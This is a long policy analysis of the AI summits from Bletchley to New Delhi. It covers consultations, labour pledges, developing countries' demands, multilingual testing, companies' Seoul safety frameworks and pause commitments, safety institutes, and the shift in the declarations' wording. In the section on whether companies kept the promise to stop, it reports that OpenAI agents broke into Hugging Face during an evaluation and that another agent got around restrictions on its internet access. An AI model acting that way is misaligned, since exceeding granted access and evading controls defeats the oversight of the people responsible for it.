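Make.org asked the public, "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?" People could submit proposals and vote for, against or neutral on other people's. Make.org's 2024 report of the same name lists 11,661 participants and 121,325 votes, about ten per participant. It lists 575 proposals, of which 502 were valid, although the consultation's results page gives 649. A proposal was in the "consensus zone" if more than 60 per cent of votes were in favour. It was controversial if 60 per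 cent or less were in favour and more than 15 per cent were against. The organisers then grouped similar proposals into 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones.

Many of the popular ideas were about control. Thirty-four proposals were to monitor the spread of AI and keep it under human control, and 27 were to limit AI to particular uses. Another 20 were for shared global rules or ethics, with suggestions such as regular reports like those of the UN's climate panel. Participants disagreed about using AI to teach in schools, paying to make AI free for everybody, and banning it altogether.

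The participants chose to take part, so their votes are not a reliable measure of public opinion. The insurer AXA and the consultancy Capgemini Invent also supported the exercise. But the result favours limits on AI, so it seems unlikely that businesses arranged it for their own benefit.

The Future Society ran the other consultation. It asked more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents how to put such ideas into practice, according to its *Citizens and Experts Unite*. The organisers presented the combined results at the OECD's Paris headquarters on 9 December 2024, two months before the summit. Make.org's announcement, *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*, lists five priorities and the results participants wanted from each.

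| What the consultations asked for | What came out of the Paris summit |
|---|---|
| An international scientific panel on AI risks | Renewed support for a UN scientific panel |
| A report card on companies' commitments, and clear thresholds for oversight | A statement that "notes" the companies' voluntary commitments and mentions no thresholds |
| A global education initiative, and a task force on jobs | Observatories to study AI's effects on jobs; education is not one of the statement's six priorities |
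| A ranking of models by sustainability, and mandatory efficiency standards | An energy observatory and a voluntary coalition |
| Shared resources and a charter for public-interest AI | Current AI, the new foundation |

Several of the successful requests were already on somebody's agenda. UN members had agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel, and Anne Bouverot's national commission had proposed a public-interest fund six months before the consultation opened. The statement left out the requests that would have let outsiders judge a company or force it to change. It omitted the report card even though Bouverot, a potential ally at the top of the organisation, had once wanted to publish how well each company met technical standards. The consultation probably gave the French agenda more legitimacy without changing it much.

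Civil society groups also joined the summit's steering committee and working groups, including ten in the group on global governance. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) judge that these groups had a "variable impact" and that their members had restricted access to the main summit.

### The pledge on AI at work

Trade unions did better in Paris than they had at Bletchley. More than 70 employers signed a pledge on the use of AI at work, according to *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025) by UNI Global Union, an international federation of service-industry unions.

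The French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025) gives six objectives:

- talks with workers' representatives about adopting AI, including collective bargaining
- training and help for workers whose skills no longer match their jobs
- health, safety and dignity at work
- recruitment without bias
- privacy, and protection from excessive monitoring by software
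- a fair distribution of the benefits, within companies and along their supply chains

The last objective covers people who label and prepare data for AI systems, often in poorer countries. Employers promised to require their AI suppliers to respect global standards for these workers, including living wages and safe workplaces. This promise is more specific than anything about labour in the declaration governments endorsed at Bletchley.

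The method of checking compliance is weaker. An international working group was to propose a short list of indicators by September 2025. Companies would then assess themselves, and the results could be combined and presented at the 2026 G7 summit in France. The text encourages audits but does not say who would carry them out or what would happen to an employer that broke its promise. Christy Hoffman, UNI's general secretary, welcomed the pledge and added that it was "not a replacement for regulation".

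Unions had allies among the organisers. The programme for the French labour ministry's event, *L'IA et l'avenir du travail* (2025), lists the deputy head of the International Trade Union Confederation beside the head of the international employers' organisation. But their support went to a separate pledge and did not bind any government.

### Open doors in New Delhi

India opened its summit to the public and gave researchers and civil society more official ways to take part than any earlier host, although governments ran the main one, a set of seven working groups. An Indian official chaired each group with co-chairs from other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment. India's Press Information Bureau reported that more than 100 countries engaged with the groups. AI Spectrum India's *India pushes inclusive AI ahead of Impact Summit 2026* reports that the Indian chair of the social inclusion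 group was Maharashtra's most senior civil servant, and that participants at its Hyderabad meeting included policymakers, academics, researchers and people from industry.

Outside experts could also join "expert engagement groups". The Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose members include technology companies, human rights groups and academics, contributed to two of them with the Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre at National Law University Delhi. GNI's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities* says that the two organisations worked with Indian officials from March 2025, nearly a year before the summit. They helped 52 civil society leaders, mostly from developing countries, travel to New Delhi. On 17 February they held an official side event for more than 400 people, about 40 per cent of them from civil society and 13 per cent from governments. Google and Amazon were among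 the sponsors.

The public programme was less balanced. Just before the summit opened, Apar Gupta, founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, examined the programme's 793 events in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026). Gupta found that government bodies helped organise about 40 per cent of them and companies and industry associations another 35 per cent, which left roughly a quarter for everybody else. Chief executives had a round table with Narendra Modi, but unions and human rights groups had no comparable meeting.

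Hickok and colleagues write that the organisers kept civil society out altogether on 19 February, the day of Modi's speech. Lack of space is an unlikely reason, since the heads of the largest AI companies spoke that day to a hall more than half empty. Security may be a better explanation. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, pointed out the contradiction during the summit. She spoke on the only all-women panel, which was held in a distant room during the last session of the last day. She also noted that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept other people away.

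Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) called civil society engagement on rights "woefully absent from the start". Hundreds of people attended the side events, so the phrase is unfair as a description of attendance, but it is close to the truth about influence on the declaration. Governments had settled the substance of the text by 10 February, before the two largest civil society meetings on 16 and 17 February.

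Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) points out that the summits had no formal procedure for taking part, so access depended on contacts and informal diplomacy. It adds that nobody had explained how negotiators would use the comments they received. The Latin American group Derechos Digitales (2026) called the gap between the side events and the declaration "evident and alarming". According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*, a coalition of digital rights groups said the summit had not properly considered grassroots proposals for transparency duties and independent oversight.

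Some critics doubted that they should go at all. Before the summit, the AI Now Institute asked in its essay *Reframing Impact* whether such meetings distracted campaigners from national politics and from local fights over data centres, where they had more power. Groups with few staff have good reason to ask this. But GNI and its partners helped bring about a promise about testing AI in more languages, which suggests that early and patient work with a host can get results.

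### Where scientists had weight

Scientists had more influence when they wrote reports at governments' request or worked at the new safety institutes than when they sat on panels. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues on the International AI Safety Report could set out the evidence on frontier AI under their own names, although they could not recommend policies. Researchers at the institutes could examine models directly.

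Scientists also disagreed with one another, which made it easier for a host to choose the advice it preferred. The Blavatnik School of Government identified three competing analyses of the problem at Bletchley. Stuart Russell thought that machines cleverer than humans could cause human extinction. Other experts, such as Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, did not share that view. Both the British government and critics of its focus on frontier risk could therefore cite leading scientists in support.

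### Which developing countries were invited?

Ten of the 28 countries listed in the Bletchley Declaration were developing countries, counting China and Türkiye. The other eight were Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. Only three of the ten are in Africa, which has more than 50 countries, and only Rwanda was on the UN's list of least developed countries.

All ten developing countries at Bletchley could endorse the Bletchley declaration, but none joined the ten rich countries and the EU that agreed on testing models the next day. The same rich countries and the EU adopted the leaders' declaration at Seoul six months later. Eight of the ten developing countries, all but Brazil and China, endorsed the ministers' statement there the following day, as did Mexico, which had not been on the Bletchley list.

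More countries endorsed the Paris statement, but many of the added countries were European. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, 36 of the 58 states listed had not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and about two-thirds of those 36 are in Europe. The number of African countries rose from three to seven, and the African Union Commission also endorsed the text. As co-chair, India had more influence over the summit than any developing country had had over earlier ones.

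In New Delhi a developing country controlled the agenda and the draft for the first time, and 90 countries eventually endorsed the declaration. Endorsement is an imperfect guide to a country's interest, however. Nigeria, one of the three African countries at Bletchley, did not endorse the declaration but did support the Trusted AI Commons, the shared library of testing tools.

### What they asked for and what they received

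Developing countries mainly asked for computing power, data and models in their own languages, training, and a say in the rules. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, made much the same case for them in Paris. He said in *Secretary-General's remarks at AI Action Summit* that most developing nations were "left out in the cold" while a few companies and countries raced ahead. He wanted digital infrastructure on an unprecedented scale and trained workers, so that people in these countries could become "active participants" instead of just users. He also urged governments to support the UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance, where every country would have a voice.

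India assigned some of these requests to a summit group on "democratising AI resources". Its remit included treating AI infrastructure and data as global public goods, according to Deccan Herald's *AI summit democratisation must mean power, not just access*.

| Request | What the summits produced | Money pledged, awarded or paid |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A voluntary charter on access to AI resources | Large private investment plans, mainly for data centres in India |
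| Local data and models | Current AI's grants for datasets and tools; companies' promise on multilingual testing | $400 million pledged to Current AI; $3.2 million awarded in its first grants |
| Skills | Voluntary principles on reskilling and a workforce playbook; a programme for responsible AI in Africa | £80 million announced for the African programme at Bletchley |
| A say in the rules | India's roles as co-chair and host; support in Paris for the UN dialogue and panel | No fund attached |

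The investment plans involve the largest sums but are the least like aid. A company that builds a data centre in India expects to earn money from it, and a university in Senegal gains nothing unless it gets affordable access. The New Delhi charter encourages such access but doesn't oblige anyone to provide it. India obtained tens of thousands of processors for its developers, but its own government paid for them.

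Promises and spending are easiest to compare for Current AI, whose first grants came to less than one per cent of the money pledged. Recipients may not have received the full amounts they were awarded. None of the hosts appears to have published a total of what developing countries have received through the summits. Guterres promised a report on "innovative voluntary financing models", which suggests he did not expect rich countries to accept fixed contributions.

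Developing countries gained more influence over the summits than over the rules for frontier AI. India could choose the themes in New Delhi, but companies still set their own thresholds for severe risk, and most of the governments able to test unreleased models are in rich countries. A participant quoted in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* thought the Paris summit had missed its chance to deal with the deep global inequalities that AI contributes to.

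### How a demand for tests in more languages became a commitment

Language models perform much better in some of the world's about 7,000 languages than in others. Companies can overlook the difference because most of their tests are in English. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) cites Microsoft research showing that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one test. The International AI Safety Report also described poor performance outside English, so campaigners could cite a source that governments had commissioned.

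Tests translated from English can still miss what local users need. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in the West, so a translated set of medical questions may leave out what Indian patients most need to ask. It is better to start with local users, as Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project did when they built a test called Samiksha with India's community health workers, who know which words patients use and how long an answer they want.

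Researchers and campaigners had argued for multilingual testing for years. GNI and the Delhi research centre then raised it in the expert groups, where they helped shape a voluntary commitment for companies. Thirteen developers accepted it on 19 February 2026 as part of the New Delhi commitments. Bhatia and colleagues describe the testing commitment as the first of its kind.

It helped that the demand suited India, which has many languages of its own and wanted a result for developing countries. It also suited the companies, because a chatbot that works well in Hindi or Swahili can win more customers. Its supporters also reached the officials early enough to influence the outcome. The demands for independent oversight did not appeal to companies in the same way, and they would also have restricted governments.

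The evidence for this history comes mostly from people with a stake in it. Jhalak Kakkar, who directs the Delhi centre, co-wrote the articles by Bhatia and colleagues and by Hickok and colleagues, and her centre took part in the activities that GNI's report describes. The campaigners certainly contributed, but it is uncertain how much the companies or Indian officials would have done without them.

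Bhatia and colleagues also worry that the promise could become a "box-checking exercise". They want independent researchers to run some of the tests and companies to publish detailed results. So far, speakers of neglected languages have been promised only tests. These can reveal a weakness, but companies must still pay for better training data to correct it.

### Small groups and large ones

A small group can agree on something specific because its members have similar interests and the means to act. The ten countries and ten companies in the Bletchley testing group included most of the world's frontier developers and the governments that oversee them. When 90 governments negotiate a text, one major power's objection can weaken a sentence for all of them, and the New Delhi declaration is correspondingly vague.

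But the small group agreed on its own priorities. People in Kenya or Brazil may use the same models and face the same dangers, yet their governments had no part in deciding which tests to run. The larger meetings also raised subjects that the small group had neglected, such as the working conditions of people who label data and the quality of AI in languages other than English.

The commitment on languages combined some of the advantages of a large summit and a small group. The summit provided the subject and the political pressure, while only thirteen companies had to accept the wording. This would be harder to do for severe risks, because a company gains customers by improving its model's Hindi but may lose money if it delays a model. For those risks, a small group of governments with access to the models probably has to do the detailed work. That is easier to justify if other countries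 can comment on the draft before the group decides.

Earlier access to drafts would also help civil society at the Geneva summit in 2027. Alanoca and Okolo ask the organisers to help participants with visas and costs in one of the world's most expensive cities. Hickok and colleagues want governments, companies and civil society to deliberate in the same sessions. Travel grants would bring more people to Geneva, but they will have little effect on the declaration if officials again finish it a week before participants arrive.

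## Which promises were kept?

Outsiders can check a promise only if it names who will act, what they will do and by when. The sixteen companies at Seoul made one such promise, to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. xAI later released a draft framework in February and promised to publish the final version by 10 May. Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that the company missed that date. The version cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is dated 20 August, more than three months late.

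Other promises in the Seoul text are almost impossible to check. The companies said they would assess a model's risks before and during training "as appropriate". Each company decides when an assessment is appropriate, so a company that skips one has not clearly broken its promise.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues tested vague promises by dividing them into yes-or-no questions. They drew 30 questions from the eight commitments that companies had made to the White House from 2023, using the commitments' own words. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions about whether the company has cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. The researchers searched for evidence from sixteen companies up to the end of 2024. A company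 scored a point only if its own public documents showed that the answer was yes.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with a zero may still have kept its promise. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but a company may have good reasons to keep its security secret, and some of the eleven hardly develop models. The scores also cover a different set of promises, so they cannot show who kept the Seoul commitments. The method is still useful for assessing those commitments, because it breaks a general claim to be responsible into specific acts that people can look for.

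### Who published a safety framework?

An early copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, shows that eleven of the twenty signatories had published a framework around the time of the Paris summit, counting xAI's draft. Four of the twenty had joined only three days before the summit, so the original sixteen are a fairer test, and ten of them had published. MLex called the companies' response "patchy" at the time. Nvidia had published its framework by March, bringing the total to twelve, and it was still twelve in December.

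| Date | Signatories with a published framework | Signatories without one |
|---|---|---|
| Around the Paris deadline, February 2025 | 11 of 20: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft) | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Nvidia, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| December 2025 | 12 of 20: the same eleven and Nvidia | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
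| 3 June 2026 | 5 of the 7 signatories in the Future of Life Institute's index: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Mistral AI and Zhipu, now called Z.ai; the index does not cover the other 13 |

IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. IBM summarised its existing rules for governing AI, and Samsung published a framework for on-device AI, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counted eight signatories without one, including all three from China.

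The June 2026 figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, including two that never accepted the Seoul commitments. By that month, Mistral and Z.ai were sixteen months late in publishing their frameworks. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires signatories whose models pose systemic risks to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. That would help the regulator, but the companies at Seoul had promised to publish their frameworks.

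### Were the frameworks any good?

A company can meet the deadline by publishing a framework that contains very little. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the commitments but complained that people paid almost no attention to what the existing safety policies contained or whether companies followed them. Several non-profits have since tried to assess both.

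The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, checked the original sixteen signatories against every part of the promise shortly after the Paris summit. It concluded that ten had fallen short, including Meta and xAI, although both had published something. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The group found the risk thresholds vague even at OpenAI and Microsoft, but it praised several companies for addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive models.

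The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit. It compares twelve frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 criteria in four groups: how a company finds risks, measures them, reduces them, and who makes the decisions. In an earlier round, SaferAI scored a company 0 per cent if it had not mentioned a practice and 100 per cent if it had carried it out in an exemplary way, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

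Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Every company did badly on stating how much risk it would accept. SaferAI wanted each company to give the probability and severity of harm it would tolerate, choose a measurable sign that a model was approaching that level, and specify how well its safeguards must then work. Most companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Seven of the twelve did not mention internal auditors.

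These standards are much stricter than the Seoul text, so a company could keep its promises and still score poorly. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The companies' inexperience therefore explains only part of the low scores.

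The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade companies on several subjects, including their safety frameworks.

| Assessment | What it covered | Standard | Result for frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | 16 original signatories | All parts of the Seoul promise | Anthropic B-; six companies F |
| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | 12 published frameworks | 65 criteria from risk management | Anthropic 34%; median 18%; Cohere 8% |
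| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 9 companies | Four indicators, with experts free to decide their weight | Anthropic B-; OpenAI C+; Google DeepMind C; Meta C-; xAI D; Alibaba and Z.ai D-; DeepSeek and Mistral F |

The last two assessments are not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Z.ai avoided an F without publishing a framework largely because of the Chinese rules it operates under.

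Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies with open models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to some of the index's tests, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published a framework, since Meta has also released open models and has published one.

The Seoul text gave nobody the job of checking compliance, so groups like these have done it. They depend mainly on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute could not assess how well companies protect their model weights and had to assume that official reports were truthful. Four of the nine companies it assessed did not answer its survey. Anthropic and Meta did, and by their own account both have substantially implemented their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues likewise warn that a documented commitment may not match what a company does.

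### Did companies keep the promise to stop?

At Seoul, the companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. METR found that by December 2025, nine frameworks contained conditions for halting a release and eight contained conditions for halting development. Six companies had both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other fourteen signatories had not published a framework with both.

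Anthropic then weakened its promise to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026. Four revisions have followed. Semafor reported in February that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own.

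The case for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. Google DeepMind had similarly written by February 2025 that whether it adopted its own safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The Seoul commitments allow companies to revise their frameworks, but the promise to stop contains no exception for competition. Anthropic did not break that promise by rewriting its policy, but it would if it went ahead with a model above its own risk threshold because a rival was close behind.

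OpenAI's behaviour later in 2026 is better evidence that companies will stop. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

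These decisions set the company back in a close race. But the training pauses followed incidents, whereas a threshold should make a developer stop before anything goes wrong. Once a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards during development, not just before release. OpenAI began releasing the first Astra model two days after confirming that it had reached that level, so safety depended on the company's own judgement that its safeguards were good enough.

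A government can also force a company to suspend a model. In June 2026, within days of Anthropic releasing its model Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and also limited access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The government used export controls to restrict Fable 5, a legal power that did not come from the summits.

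### The governments' thresholds and access to models

Governments did worse than companies on thresholds. At Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU hoped to have proposals on severe-risk thresholds ready for the Paris summit. The OECD held a public consultation on thresholds in the summer of 2024, but the governments do not seem to have published any joint proposals. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains a threshold. The ministers had called their deadline an "ambition", so missing it did not strictly break a promise.

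Some governments have since gone further on their own. California's law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law sets the level of harm, but each company still decides which capabilities could lead to it. Under the EU's code of practice, companies set risk levels and must include at least one that their model has not yet reached.

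Companies have done better at giving governments access to models before release, though they began slowly. In April 2024, five months after Bletchley, Politico reported that the British institute still could not test most of the leading companies' new models before release. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute. The two institutes then jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings in November and December.

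Only some of the companies have come close to the testing that governments and companies described at Bletchley. The Future of Life Institute praised OpenAI's external testing in 2026. It gave xAI a D- and Mistral an F for risk assessment, although both had accepted the Bletchley statement on testing. Those grades also cover internal tests, so they do not prove that either company refused to give a government access.

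### What happened to the safety institutes?

Britain and the United States have kept their institutes but changed their purpose. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's founders had planned for it to study bias as one of AI's effects on society, so this part of the plan from Bletchley lasted little more than a year.

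The American institute, which began as a partner of foreign safety institutes, changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still tests models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and remains the government's main contact for companies that want voluntary testing. But it also assesses foreign AI systems and is supposed to protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad.

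Governments linked their AI safety institutes within six months of the Seoul summit. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as members. Kenya was the only developing country among them. Members have since run joint tests of, for example, how the same model behaves in different languages and whether different teams get comparable results.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The word "safety" disappeared from this name too. The new name describes the technical work quite accurately and may make it easier for a government that dislikes talk of AI safety to remain a member, but it makes the purpose of the measurements less clear.

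### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also asked for a scientific report in time for their next summit and received one. A new edition has come out before each summit since.

| Edition | Published | Contributors | Next summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 experts | Seoul |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 experts | Paris |
| Second full report | February 2026 | More than 100 experts | New Delhi |

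The draft released at Seoul had the longer title *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Yoshua Bengio has chaired every edition, and the British institute provides the secretariat. The report is not allowed to recommend policies. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates, and what techniques exist for managing them. It divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider effects on society, such as on jobs. Because AI changes too fast for an annual report to keep up, the team also published two shorter updates in October and November 2025.

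Governments take part through an advisory panel. For the first full report, 30 countries, including China and the United States, each nominated a representative, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD. Panel members comment on drafts, but the writers have the final say over the content. A government that "backs" the report therefore supports the exercise but does not necessarily accept every finding.

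Time magazine reported in February 2026 that the United States had not backed the second full report, despite commenting on earlier drafts. The report was still published, with the support of around 30 countries and international organisations. But the American decision weakened the claim that all the leading AI powers share the same scientific starting point. Being able to make that claim was the main reason for having governments on the panel.

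The International AI Safety Report also covers the companies' promises. Its 2026 edition cites METR's comparison, SaferAI's grades and the frameworks of companies including Amazon, Microsoft, Naver and G42. This brings METR's and SaferAI's findings to governments that might otherwise never read them, but it does not oblige any government to respond.

### Which promises are now law?

The promise to publish a safety framework has become a legal duty for some developers. California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company can change its framework, but it must publish the new version and justify any important change within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute also lists laws in New York and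 Illinois that are in force or due to take effect.

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and providers can use the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code contains a version of the promise to stop, since signatories agree to continue with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it in Europe.

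These laws do not cover every company that missed the Seoul deadline. California requires only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework, a threshold that probably excludes some of the smaller signatories. The EU's rules apply only to companies that offer their models in Europe, and the code requires them to give the full framework to the regulator, not to the public. The Seoul promise is still voluntary for signatories outside both sets of rules.

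## Why did the agenda move from frontier safety to innovation and impact?

The Bletchley Park declaration uses "risk" or "risks" 18 times, while the New Delhi declaration, issued 27 months later, uses neither word. Between the two summits, the series gained new hosts and many new members, the United States changed presidents, and governments began to compete harder for AI investment. Any of these could explain the change, but some happened too late to explain the Paris agenda.

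### Counting words in the four declarations

The author counted the figures below by hand from the copies published by the UK government, the Prime Minister of Canada and India's Ministry of External Affairs, and for Seoul from the leaders' *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The count includes New Delhi's section headings but no titles or lists of endorsers. Figures in brackets are uses per thousand words.

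| Text | Words | "Safety" | "Risk(s)" | "Catastrophic" | "Innovation" | "Access" | "Development" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 1,135 | 12 (10.6) | 18 (15.9) | 1 (0.9) | 2 (1.8) | 0 | 5 (4.4) |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 682 | 8 (11.7) | 4 (5.9) | 0 | 3 (4.4) | 0 | 7 (10.3) |
| Paris, February 2025 | 796 | 4 (5.0) | 1 (1.3) | 0 | 3 (3.8) | 0 | 8 (10.1) |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 916 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 (4.4) | 7 (7.6) | 11 (12.0) |

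"Risk" became much rarer at Seoul, while "safety" remained common there and declined afterwards. Even at Seoul, three of the eight uses of "safety" are in the phrase "safety, innovation and inclusivity", and three more are in the names of a summit or document. Two of the four uses in Paris refer to the earlier summits. Singh and colleagues report higher figures for Bletchley (15) and Paris (six), which match this count if "safe" is included. Seoul then has 12 uses and New Delhi still has none.

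Lack of space does not fully explain why the agenda moved away from frontier safety. Bletchley's text is the longest of the four, so later negotiators had room to add access and jobs and still keep a paragraph on severe risks.

Some of the other figures are misleading. Four of Bletchley's five uses of "development" concern economic or sustainable development, but only one of New Delhi's eleven does. New Delhi's other ten are about such things as workforce development, or research and development, so the higher count isn't evidence of a turn towards poorer countries. The count also leaves out near-synonyms, such as "security" in New Delhi and "accessibility" in Paris, and the ministers' statement at Seoul, which has far more on severe risks than the leaders' declaration. The count is good evidence of what governments chose to emphasise together in public, but it can't show why they did so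 or how much safety work they were doing elsewhere.

### What the dates rule out

The French plans changed before the American election in November 2024, so Donald Trump's return to office did not cause that change. The Seoul Declaration, which the United States adopted under President Biden in May 2024, refers to a future "AI Action Summit" in France, and Anne Bouverot was already defending the new title that July.

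The election is a much better explanation for the American refusal to sign in Paris. It may also explain some of the wording in New Delhi, since any host that wanted an American endorsement now knew which words to avoid. India's theme of "Safe and Trusted AI" had become "Secure and Trusted AI" in the draft that the Council of the European Union circulated. The draft does not record who asked for the change. India had its own reasons for choosing diffusion as its theme, so American pressure probably affected the wording more than the subject.

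DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025, weeks before the Paris summit, which was probably too late to shape the summit's agenda. French envoys had already been working for months, and investors could hardly have arranged €109 billion in pledges in the time that remained. The model may have encouraged governments to compete harder afterwards, because it made the American lead look smaller than investors had thought.

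Competition for investment in general began earlier and fits the record better. If it drove the change, hosts would use their summits to attract money, as France and India both did. There is also some evidence in the texts, where investment went from a reason for concern to something governments wanted to encourage. At Bletchley, governments gave "the acceleration of investment in technology" as one reason why understanding the risks was urgent. In Paris 15 months later, they wanted to share knowledge "to foster investments for sustainable AI systems".

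### The hosts and their guests

A simpler explanation is that each host promoted its own interests. Velasco and colleagues observed before the Paris summit that the summits' main focus had "largely followed the host country's national priorities". This would explain why the agenda changed sharply when the host changed, and why Seoul resembled Bletchley, since Britain helped to organise both.

National interest alone does not explain why successive hosts moved in the same direction. One reason may be that the early hosts had expertise in advanced AI safety that, as Velasco and colleagues note, later hosts might not share to the same degree. Competition for investment probably also contributed, since it gave France and India, two very different countries, a similar reason to talk about opportunity.

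The growing membership explains less of the shift than it first appears to. Countries without a frontier developer may well care more about access to AI than about restraining it, and uses of the word "access" rose from zero to seven when a developing country became host. But uses of "safety" had already fallen by half in Paris, where most of the new endorsers were European. Nearly all of the original 28 countries also endorsed the New Delhi text, so the newcomers did not impose it on them. And since the host chooses whom to invite, the broader agenda may have caused the longer guest list as much as it resulted from it.

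Poorer countries also have strong reasons to want safer models. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* quotes figures that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, took from the World Development Report 2026. High-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams, and low-income countries have six. A government with no such team is poorly prepared if somebody uses a frontier model to attack its hospitals or banks.

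### Fading warnings and an unguarded agenda

Another possible reason is that the warnings of 2023 lost their political force. People had signed letters about extinction and a pause in AI training, and then two years passed without a catastrophe. If so, politicians should lose interest even if experts keep warning them, and regain it when something alarming happens. The record up to early 2026 fits this fairly well. The International AI Safety Report drew on more experts with each edition, while the British minister for AI welcomed the move away from long-term questions. This explanation is hard to separate from the competition for investment, though, because a minister who wants new data centres has a motive to find the warnings unconvincing.

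No institution could keep severe risks on the agenda. Velasco and colleagues had warned that when the host sets the agenda, important work already under way may suffer if the host doesn't prioritise it. If so, tasks with a permanent owner should survive a change of host, while others lapse. The scientific report had a secretariat in the British institute and has continued. The governments' proposals on severe-risk thresholds had no named author and seem to have disappeared. The lack of an institution explains why the agenda could move, but not why it moved towards innovation and impact, since it would have made a move towards stricter safety rules just as easy.

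The agenda changed mostly because of the hosts' interests, and it moved toward innovation and impact partly because of competition for investment. The American government became influential later, and it affected the wording more than the choice of subject.

### A widening or a retreat?

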